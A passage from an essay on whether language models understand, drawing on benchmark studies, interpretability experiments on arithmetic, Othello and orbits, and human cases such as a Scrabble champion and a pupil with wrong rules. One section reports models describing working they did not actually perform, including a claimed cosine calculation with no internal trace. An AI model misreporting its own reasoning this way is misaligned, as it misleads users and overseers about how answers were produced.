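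Asking a machine about its own reasoning is less useful. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about the mathematician Vera T. Sós. It replied that Vera is a woman's name. Fortnow thought this was a good effort, but Rapaport asked how he knew it was more than another plausible piece of text. The explanation would sound sensible even if it didn't describe what had happened, and only evidence from inside the model could show whether it did.

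Testers can instead alter a familiar problem. A complete table of replies is physically impossible, but a machine might still have stored answers to the questions people are most likely to ask. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in school arithmetic problems and found that language models became less accurate. Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added irrelevant remarks. One problem, for example, mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

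If the models had only been retrieving whole answers, they would have failed completely once the numbers were changed. They still solved many of the altered problems, so they must have worked out part of each answer. But subtracting the small kiwis suggests that the models, like schoolchildren, sometimes relied on the usual form of such problems, in which every number is used, instead of on what the sentence meant.

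Uneven accuracy is another sign of stored answers, but it does not rule out calculation. Razeghi and colleagues found that models did better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in their training text. However, a method of calculation can be more reliable on some numbers than on others, and people also find familiar numbers easier. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (Ben Slama and Armetta, 2026) therefore goes too far in taking the finding to show that the models merely reproduce memorised sequences.

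Ben Slama and Armetta train a small model to write out each step of a multiplication. For 5,847 × 2, it should multiply 7 by 2, write the 4, carry the 1 and continue until it reaches 11,694. These steps might play no part in producing the answer, since a device that had looked the answer up could print them too. But a language model predicts each new word from the text so far, including its own working, so the steps may help to produce the answer. To check, a tester could change a carried digit halfway through and see whether the final answer changes with it.

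### Defining a concept and failing to use it

An exam contains only a few of the questions that an examiner could ask. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why a few questions are usually enough to test whether a person understands a concept, but might not be enough for a machine. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that classifies each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct, and the set *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions for which *f*\* is the only interpretation in *F*ₕ that gives every correct answer.

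For example, the lines of a haiku have five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand this in only two ways, by thinking that the pattern is five, eight and five or that any three-line poem will do. A single five-eight-five poem would then be a keystone, because only people with the right rule would reject it. But if the poem wasn't about frogs, a machine that accepted only poems about frogs would also reject it. The machine would pass the test even though it was wrong about most haiku.

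Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, supposedly elaborate façades with nothing behind them. A table that held only the answers to the examination would be an extreme case. By their argument, the teacher could trust the pupil but not the device because a test that rules out every human misunderstanding may fail to rule out many others.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It first asked them to define each concept, treating a correct definition as an answer that would show understanding in a person. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. They then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, produce their own examples, and edit existing ones. Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40 per cent of the time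 at each of the last two tasks.

The models got about 27 per cent of the questions on sorting examples wrong. Guessing would get half of these questions right, so the researchers doubled the proportion of wrong answers to make a score of 1 mean guessing. This gave the reported failure rate of 0.55.

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that didn't rhyme, and then apparently recognised that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. People do fail to find rhymes, but someone who knew that two words didn't rhyme would be unlikely to offer them as a rhyme. The model's final judgement also counts in its favour, because it applied the concept of rhyme correctly.

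The study by Mancoridis and colleagues assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, and treats this as true by definition. But many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter, and students who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree about whether it occurs in a particular Reddit post, the kind of example the study used for psychology. Without results from people on the same tasks, it's hard to know how much of the models' failure rate reflects misunderstanding rather than ordinary lack of skill. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

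Definitions are a particularly weak test for a language model, because its training text contains so many of them. The other tasks are better tests. Some of the examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training had ended, so the models couldn't have memorised those. The models sorted nearly three quarters of all the examples correctly, well above guessing. They had therefore learned more than the definitions, but they applied it unreliably.

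### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how systems cope with unfamiliar tasks. The test places a system in a series of game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve every environment at the test's launch in March 2026, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

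By November, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Mowshowitz's post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

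The same model's score therefore differed by almost 30 points depending on the set-up around it. Lin argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that evaluators should always test and describe the whole deployed system, including its instructions, tools and memory. In one of Lin's examples, a model that could query genetics databases scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

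Supporters of the systems reply should welcome this, because they already count the operator's notes as part of what understands. If the adapted set-up only lets the model keep better notes, the score reflects the combined system's own competence. But if it includes hints about how such games work, some of the competence belongs to the people who wrote the hints.

A high score rules out stored solutions as long as the environments used for scoring have stayed secret. It can't rule out practice on similar games, which companies could have provided between March and November. People also learn through practice, but a test of how someone copes with unfamiliar tasks becomes less informative as the tasks become familiar.

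### Proofs that nobody had written

A new proof of an open problem is an extreme case of an unfamiliar task, because nobody has a complete answer for a machine to store. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, 2026) called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

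The question concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no such limit holds for the permanent.

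Aaronson notes that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so their correctness doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the author. The models may well have reused lemmas and techniques from earlier mathematics, but there was no complete proof for them to retrieve. Blind search is an equally poor explanation. A program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually reach a correct one, but the number of possibilities grows so quickly with length that it wouldn't finish in any realistic time. So the models probably had some way of telling promising steps from hopeless ones.

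None of this affects Searle's argument, because he grants from the start that the machine performs perfectly. If the operator did all the model's calculations by hand, he could produce the proof without learning that it was about grids of numbers, or even that it was a proof. Searle's argument would be no weaker if the theorem were harder or the answers were new to everyone outside the room, because someone who rejects it would still have to explain why the operator's ignorance doesn't matter.

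The proofs are more relevant to understanding in the sense of grasping why something is so. But a correct proof is not conclusive, since Lean can verify every step and few people would say it grasps the theorem. An examiner could ask where the argument would fail if the determinant replaced the permanent. It must fail somewhere, because otherwise it would prove something false. A system that could find the place, and do the same for other altered versions, would give good evidence that it knew what made the proof work.

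### Errors that people would not make

Language models have made strange mistakes alongside impressive successes. Rapaport quotes a correspondent who asked ChatGPT, in or before January 2024, for an anagram of "threads" that used all seven letters. It suggested "struther", which has eight letters and isn't a word. When he pointed out that "threads" has no "u", it apologised and suggested "struther" again.

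Such a mistake needn't count against knowing what the word means. A language model receives text as tokens, which don't directly show how words are spelled. Someone who learned English by ear and can't read would be hopeless at anagrams but would know what threads are. Repeating the answer after the correction is more worrying, because the correction was in plain English and the model failed to use it.

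An error is evidence against understanding only if it concerns the thing the system is supposed to understand, so being bad at anagrams is not evidence against knowing about sewing. Offering two words that don't rhyme as a rhyme is evidence against a firm grasp of rhyme, whether or not a human would ever do it.

Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Lin credits current models with a good deal of functional understanding in limited areas, but not with the human kind. A model that defines a concept and then misapplies it has failed to use information appropriately across tasks, so the error counts against functional as well as human-like understanding, at least for that concept.

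Failing to seem human does not show that a machine lacks intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Turing never claimed that everything intelligent would succeed in his imitation game. A machine that refused to lie would lose as soon as somebody asked whether it was a machine. Block would call his Martians intelligent even if they made mistakes that we find bizarre.

Unfamiliar errors weaken the inference from one success to another. A person who can explain a legal rule clearly can usually recognise a simple breach of it, so an examiner doesn't have to test both abilities. If one ability is a less reliable sign of another in a model, the examiner has to test each separately, with fresh questions.

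Errors can also be better evidence of how a system works than successes. If the multiplying device that runs a program stores the wrong value for 7 × 6, its mistakes all involve those two digits. A tester who noticed this could infer, without opening the device, that it builds its answers from the products of single digits.

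## What looking inside a model can show

A tester who suspects that a multiplying device builds its answers from the products of single digits can check by opening it and changing one stored product. If the tester changes the product for 7 × 6 from 42 to 43, the answer to 47 × 36 should rise by 1 and the answer to 74 × 36 by 10. If both changes appear, the device uses that product.

If Block is right that intelligence depends on the processing behind a system's behaviour, experiments like this give evidence about whether a system is intelligent. They are harder to run on a language model because nobody wrote its rules. Training adjusted billions of parameters, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they do. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

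### Changing a state and watching the answer

As a neural network processes a text, each of its units takes a numerical value. Researchers look for a pattern in these values that appears whenever the text involves a particular thing. They may train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell from the values alone whether the thing is present. If the probe succeeds, the network contains the information but may not use it. Similarly, a multiplication program that looks up its answer in a table but also prints rows of working contains information about carried digits that it doesn't use to get the answer. To find out whether the network uses a pattern, researchers change the pattern and check whether the outputs change as they would expect if the pattern represented what they think it does.

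*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern appeared in response to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and to images of it. It reached its full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its usual maximum, every conversation turned to the bridge, and the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about its physical form.

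The pattern clearly affects what the model says, but pushing a model towards one topic reveals little about how it reasons. In a more precise test, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". The model might have stored that answer whole, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers found a group of patterns for Texas that seemed to link the two cities. They suppressed this group and activated the patterns for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

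If the model had retrieved the answer from a single stored entry, there would have been no representation of Texas to replace, so it must have been using the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut to Austin that skipped this step, so the model was apparently using both routes at once.

The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues trace the steps in a simplified copy of the model whose parts are easier to interpret, then test the main steps in the original. They got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Such results can prove that a mechanism exists, but failing to find one is very weak evidence that it is absent.

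### From stored sums to rotating angles

Researchers can analyse a small enough network directly, without a simplified copy. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 113. The inputs run from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, about 3,830, and kept the rest to test it.

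At first the network got every training sum right and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it suddenly became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how it was adding *a* and *b*:

1. It turns each number into an angle, 2π*ka*/113 for *a* and 2π*kb*/113 for *b*, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how fast the angle turns as the number grows.
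2. It combines the two angles with the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching formula for sines. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the network never has to divide by 113.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which equals 1 if *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and chooses the answer with the highest total.

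A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer to 55 + 71 modulo 113, which is 13, scores 1. The wrong answer 21 scores 0.998, because it is eight places away and 14 × 8 is one short of 113. If all five frequencies count equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores about 1.4.

Interventions confirmed this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output worsened its performance, while removing everything else improved it slightly. The researchers also replaced the values of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and the network was as accurate as before.

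The same approach shows how storing answers differs from calculating them. Removing five frequencies should do little harm to a network that has memorised its sums one by one, because that information should be spread over all the frequencies, but a network that calculates with those five should fail without them. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training, removing the five frequencies from the network's output and checking how well it still did on its training sums.

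| Passes through the training sums | Training sums | Unseen sums | Training sums without the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Quickly become perfect | Poor | Improve |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Perfect | Poor | Get steadily worse |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Perfect | Suddenly become almost perfect | Stay poor |

An examiner would have seen no change in either score during the 8,000 passes in the middle row, but the network was gradually replacing stored answers with a calculation. The researchers had penalised large parameters during training, and in the last phase this penalty removed the stored answers, which took up more of the network than the calculation did. The score on unseen sums did not improve until then.

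Training can also produce other methods of modular addition. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who found networks that used a different algorithm, which they named "pizza", and networks that ran several algorithms in parallel. Two networks can therefore be input-output equivalent over all 12,769 sums without being organisationally equivalent.

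It would be wrong to conclude that the network knows what addition is, because it accepts only 113 number symbols and nothing connects them with counting. Like the person who memorised Levesque's pamphlet, it has a method that works for every sum it can receive. But the network found its method by itself from a list of examples, while the person got theirs from the pamphlet.

### A board that the network never saw

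In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square, because the disc there may have changed colour several times.

Beckmann and Queloz describe how Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of game moves. It learned to suggest legal moves, even in games with an opening the researchers had kept out of its training. They then trained probes to read the state of each square on the board from the network's internal values. Simple probes failed, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent.

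A complex probe might compute much of the board itself. Another team, led by Neel Nanda, addressed this problem by using simple probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black discs from white. These probes could read the whole board almost perfectly. Both teams also changed a disc in the network's internal board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

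Li compares the network to a crow that listens through a window to people calling out their moves in a board game. The crow starts calling out legal moves too, and someone finds seeds on its perch arranged like the pieces on the board. If that person rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls out a move that fits the new arrangement, it is hard to believe that the crow only repeats sounds.

Later work showed that the network keeps its board up to date partly through many narrow rules, such as one that changes particular squares only after someone plays A4 while certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other units track how far the game has gone, and near the end of a game the network seems to rely less on its board. These findings suggest that the network has no single general rule for turning over trapped discs, but they don't rule out a board, since many narrow rules can together maintain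 one.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such networks can use the board for anything else. They invented new tasks by randomly labelling each board position 0 or 1, and gave the networks a few examples to learn from. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 for this consistency, where 1 is perfect, and one with no previous training scored 0.708, so the Othello training had not helped.

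They also trained another type of network to reproduce the board. These networks often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned roughly as much about the board as they needed to choose moves.

Both sets of results could be right, because a network can use an internal board to choose moves without being able to use it for a new task. A person who knew where the discs were could immediately say which player had more. If understanding a position includes being able to use that knowledge in new ways, an internal board that helps only with legal moves is a rather limited form of understanding.

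### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out any working. It could have memorised all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, or it could have learned to add columns and carry, as children do. Lindsey and colleagues found that it does neither. When it adds 36 and 59, two paths run in parallel:

- One path works roughly. It registers that the problem is something near 36 plus something near 60, and estimates that the sum is near 92.
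- The other path considers only the last digits. It contains patterns that act as a small lookup table, one of which responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and indicates that the answer ends in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer, the reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

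The researchers found no sign that the model had used the schoolbook method it described. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations but learned to do them separately. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a more worrying example. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but researchers could find no trace of it. When it wrote out its steps for the square root of 0.64, though, they found the step it described, taking the square root of 64. Looking inside a model can therefore sometimes show whether it did the working it wrote out.

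The model also uses the small table when the text contains no explicit sum. The pattern for 6 plus 9 appeared when the model was predicting the year in a reference to the journal *Polymer*. The volume number was 36 and the journal began in 1960, so the year had to be 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the pattern with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

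So one system can contain both a table and an algorithm, as the program device does. Claude's table of single-digit sums supplies one step in many different calculations, while each entry in Block's machine supplies a complete reply to one conversation, so having the table does not make Claude a machine like Block's. Calling a model a lookup table is therefore too vague unless one also says which of its steps are stored and how many different problems use them.

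Nikankin and colleagues, whose work Vafa and colleagues cite, found that a language model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that each help with some sums. The two paths for 36 + 59 fit that description quite well. If the estimate is too far off, the answer will have the right last digit but be wrong by ten, as it would be for a pupil who forgot to carry.

There is also evidence of more general machinery. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that language models represent numbers along a helix, which winds round like the tiny network's circles but also rises as the numbers grow. The models then add in a way that resembles turning the hands of a clock. The interpretability company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.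 The model seems to use the same machinery for several tasks that have the structure of addition, which it would not need to do if it had separate tricks for months, hours and sums.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to interpret these findings. They start from the common philosophical view that understanding something means grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by the kind of connection grasped.

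| Tier | What the system connects | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different descriptions or images of one thing | The pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Things and their properties, including facts that change | Recall of facts about people and places; the Othello board |
| Principled understanding | Many separate facts, through a rule that produces them all | The calculation modulo 113 |

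The tiers make the disagreement easier to handle, because someone can accept that a model has a concept of a bridge and still doubt that it grasps any principles. But the evidence for the higher tiers comes from systems further removed from ordinary conversation. Templeton and colleagues found the bridge pattern in a commercial language model. The best evidence for tracking a changing world comes from a network that only plays Othello, and the best evidence for grasping a principle comes from one that can only add.

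Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of memorised passages, shallow shortcuts and general procedures, which all contribute to the same answer. They don't think a model's good mechanisms cancel out its bad ones. For example, researchers found a mechanism that correctly handles the logical form of a syllogism. But a model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how believable the sentences were and outweighed the logical one.

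Researchers can sometimes separate these mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz report that Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite text word for word and to answer factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its logical reasoning and could still answer questions about a passage it was given. This separation is rougher than the one Nanda and colleagues saw in their tiny network, where stored answers and a general method also occupied different parts of the same parameters.

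Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a right answer doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it, and that we therefore can't trust a model as we would trust a person who reached the same answer by understanding. If they are right, "Does the model understand?" often has no single answer, even for one model and one subject. A model might answer one question about syllogisms by using their logical form and the next by judging whether the conclusion sounds plausible.

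### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that its orbit was an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained why orbits are elliptical, using a law in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned this law.

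Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Across five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, and none was Newton's law of gravitation. In one, the force depended on the mass of just one of the two bodies and not on distance. When they gave another model direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

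This was a test of what the network could learn next, not an inspection of its workings. Vafa and colleagues chose it because the internal mechanisms of large models are hard to interpret and may not reveal how a model will behave on new data. The result is strong evidence that this network had not organised what it had learned around Newton's law.

That result doesn't show that transformers can't do so. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins. The network started training with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and it never fully learned which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues gave new networks ordinary coordinates instead, added small random errors during training so that mistakes would not build up,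 and varied how many past positions the networks could use.

When a network could use the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. When a network could use only the last two, it was the other way round. This suggests that the first network relied on the geometry of the orbit, as Kepler did, and the second on the force, as Newton did, although both had trained on the same kind of orbits.

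The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. Without any force on it, a planet would move as far in the next interval as in the last, and in the same direction. To predict the next position from the last two, a network has to make that projection and then correct it for the Sun's pull, so it can hardly avoid calculating something like the force. Liu and colleagues got a Newtonian network by giving it only the last two positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse. The network that could fit ellipses made better predictions.

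They used probes and did not intervene, so the networks may contain these quantities without using them. A good next experiment would be to double the force represented inside the network and see whether the predicted orbit bends as it should. Still, the two studies make a strong case against judging networks by their predictions alone, because networks that all predicted orbits well apparently did so in different ways, using a patchwork of rules, ellipses or forces.

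### Structure or more syntax

Some critics say that language models must rely on memorised patterns because their training only rewarded them for predicting the next word. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reply that this misunderstands how optimisation works. The network that learned to add modulo 113 supports their reply, because it shows that a simple goal can produce a complicated mechanism. Its training rewarded only right answers and small parameters, but it learned to add using sines and cosines.

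This matters most for Block's question of whether a system's processing is rich enough to count as intelligent. Researchers can now look inside a real system and show that, for at least some questions, it combines intermediate results and reuses them elsewhere. In those cases it is nothing like Block's table. But these findings don't establish how much richness intelligence requires.

Defenders of machine understanding argue that if understanding is grasping connections, then an internal state that links many descriptions of Texas and helps produce the right answers about it is part of understanding, not just a sign of it.

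A follower of Searle can accept every experiment and still call the results more syntax. Suppose the operator did Claude's calculations by hand, and someone replaced one long list of numbers on his scratch paper with another. He would hand out a different symbol at the end without knowing that the calculation now placed Dallas in California. The researchers named the original list "Texas", and they could do so because they can read English.

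The name is not arbitrary, though, because it led to the prediction that the answer would become "Sacramento", and that prediction could have failed. Beckmann and Queloz also discuss the idea that a state can get its content from its history. If training preserved a state because it helped the model respond correctly to mentions of the bridge, then the state's function is to represent the bridge, and a model that applies it to its own body has made a mistake. On this view, the state would be about the bridge even if no researcher had ever found the state. Searle would answer that a function of this kind is just another causal connection, which means nothing to the operator. Interventions can show what a state does in the model, but the two sides disagree about whether that is enough for meaning.

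The case for conceptual understanding would be much weaker if most of the internal states that researchers have labelled turned out to serve only one narrow task. For example, swapping the model's internal state for Texas with the one for California might change its answer about the capital but not its answers about the largest city and the governor. That internal state would then look like part of a trick for naming capitals rather than a representation of Texas. Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello already cast some doubt on the claim that a network with an internal representation of the board understands the game.

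It is harder to say what could change the mind of someone who follows Searle. A more elegant calculation inside a model would not, because his argument is supposed to apply to every program, but evidence about brains might. If surgeons could replace neurons with chips, as Chalmers imagines, and could independently confirm that the person still understood, Searle's followers would have to explain what the neurons' chemistry had been contributing. If understanding disappeared, the defenders would have to explain why. Nobody knows how to do this experiment, and the hardest part would be finding a test of understanding that didn't rely on what the person said and did.

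## People who give right answers without understanding

People can give right answers without understanding them, and others can often discover this by asking the right questions. Scrabble tournaments and school arithmetic provide well-documented examples, though they are less extreme than Searle's imaginary operator.

### A French champion who speaks no French

In July 2015 Nigel Richards, a New Zealander, beat 74 other players to win the French-language Scrabble world championship, according to DW's *The French-language Scrabble champion doesn't speak French* (2015). He had begun memorising the French word list about nine weeks earlier. In NPR's *New Zealander Wins French Scrabble Title, But Doesn't Speak French* (2015), the journalist and tournament player Stefan Fatsis says he thinks Richards could count to ten and say "bonjour", but not much more.

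In the Defector profile *From TED To PERNOCTATED, Scrabble's Best Player Knows No Limits*, Fatsis reports that Richards looks through pages of words and can later picture the page. He can't recall a word he has only heard. French Scrabble allows 386,000 words, and the most useful are the 167,000 with two to nine letters. Fatsis guessed in 2015 that Richards had memorised all of those.

Richards therefore has something like a lookup table for one question, whether a string of letters is allowed. It is good enough that he successfully challenged invalid words his opponents played during the championship (NPR, *Winner of French Scrabble Title Does Not Speak French*, 2015).

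Knowing which words are allowed doesn't tell a Scrabble player which one to play. ESPN's *Nigel Richards* quotes a friend who compares the choice to managing risk, because a player has to weigh the points for a word now against what it makes possible over the next few turns. Once no tiles are left to draw, each player can work out what the other holds, and a computer can calculate the best moves. Francis Desjardins, a French-language champion, and the programmer Gilles Blanchette used such calculations to check the endings of 588 of Richards's games. Richards made 11 mistakes in 919 moves, or 1.2 per cent. Opponents who had once ranked in the top ten in North America or the world made 202 mistakes in 432 moves, or 47 per cent. Richards can't have looked these moves up, because two games hardly ever reach the same position.

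In 2024 Richards also won the Spanish-language title, after studying the word list for a year. *A New Zealander studied for a year to win the Spanish world Scrabble title* (Graham-McLay, 2024) reports that he won 23 of his 24 games, while the defending champion, who speaks Spanish, came second with 18 wins. Spanish tiles have different values from English ones, and Spanish has thousands more words of seven to nine letters, so Richards had to change his strategy as well as learn new words.

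Richards could do all this without knowing what the words meant, because a word's meaning doesn't affect its score. He could play "miauler", for example, without knowing that it means "to meow". His friend Liz Fagerlund said in 2015 that he wouldn't know the meanings and couldn't hold a conversation in French. Her evidence is informal, and Richards rarely talks to reporters, but anyone could check it by asking him in French what noise a cat makes. He would have no reply to give, because he has learned only words, whereas Block's imagined memoriser has learned whole replies in a foreign language.

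His titles are excellent evidence that he understands Scrabble, but they are almost no help in judging how well he knows French. The example of Searle's operator is harder to dismiss, because answering questions about a story does seem to require knowing what its words mean.

Even in English, his own language, Richards can play a word without showing that he knows its meaning. He once played "pernoctated", which means "spent the night in vigil or prayer". When another player asked whether he knew the meaning, he answered, "The past tense of pernoctate." He may have been joking, but the answer is correct, and someone could give it knowing only how English verbs form the past tense.

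Most Scrabble experts speak the language they play in, but they may make little use of what the words mean. In *Does richness lose its luster?*, Hargreaves and colleagues asked people to decide whether strings of letters were words. People usually recognise words for concrete things faster than words for abstract ones, which suggests that meaning helps them. The difference was smaller for Scrabble experts, who were also faster than novices. The two groups may have differed in some other way that the researchers didn't measure. But if the finding is right, even someone who understands a word can classify it correctly without using that understanding.

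### A good pupil with the wrong rules

Benny was a twelve-year-old American whose teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics. Since second grade he had followed a course called Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), in which children worked alone through printed exercises and tests. An aide marked their answers against a key, and they could move on if they scored at least 80 per cent. Benny had completed more units than most of his class. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes what he said when asked about his work.

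| Problem | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 2 + 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 2/10 as a decimal | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3/10 + 4/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| 6/10 + 20/100 | 26/110 | 8/10 |

To add or multiply decimals, Benny ignored the decimal points and treated the digits as whole numbers, then gave the answer as many decimal places as the original numbers had in total. This method is wrong for addition but standard for multiplication, so no exercise on multiplying decimals could have revealed his misunderstanding. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the numerator and denominator and put a point in the result, so 2/10 became 12 and then 1.2.

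Benny applied his rules consistently, could explain them, and stuck to them under questioning, so he wasn't guessing. He wasn't retrieving stored answers either, because his rules would produce an answer to a sum he had never seen, as a program would. But he had no idea why the rules should work. He told Erlwanger that fractions had "100 different kinds of rules" and that somebody very clever must have spent about fifty years inventing them.

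The answer key helps explain why the course never corrected Benny. It listed only one answer to each question, so the aide would mark 2/4 wrong if the key said 1/2. Benny knew the two were equal, and he reasonably concluded that a wrong mark often meant only that he had written the right answer in the wrong form. He then applied this to answers that really were wrong. If he scored below 80 per cent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit, which he called "a wild goose chase". His marks therefore partly measured how well he could predict the key, and he lost marks when he understood something the key didn't allow for.

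Erlwanger exposed the rules by asking Benny to explain them and then changing the question slightly. Benny said that 4/11 was 1.5. When Erlwanger asked about 11/4, Benny said that it was 1.5 too. One of these fractions is less than a half and the other is more than two and a half, but he saw nothing wrong with their being equal. He said that 2 + 0.3 would be 0.5 in decimals, 2.3 "in pictures" and 2 3/10 in fractions. So he knew what happens when someone adds a bit to two whole things, but he didn't connect this with the written decimals.

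Erlwanger visited the school twice a week for eight weeks, first exploring Benny's ideas and then giving him remedial lessons. He interviewed Benny again five weeks after the visits ended. Benny could now write 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as 0.08, but he still said that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07 and that 3/10 + 4/10 was 0.7. When Erlwanger pointed out the difference, Benny explained that there weren't any decimals in the second problem.

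But measurements that conflicted with his rule had also started to bother Benny. He was 157.5 centimetres tall and his friend was 145.5, and he knew that their heights added up to 303 centimetres. His own rule gave 30.30, about the length of a school ruler. He found similar conflicts in other measurements and seemed determined to explain them. The answer key had never had this effect, because Benny learned from a wrong mark only that his answer differed from somebody else's, whereas he could use measurements to check the answer himself.

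Erlwanger blames the course for Benny's ideas. One case can't establish that, since pupils in ordinary classrooms also invent strange rules, but it does show that a pupil can make good progress through a long series of tests without understanding what they are about.

### Knowing what to do and knowing why

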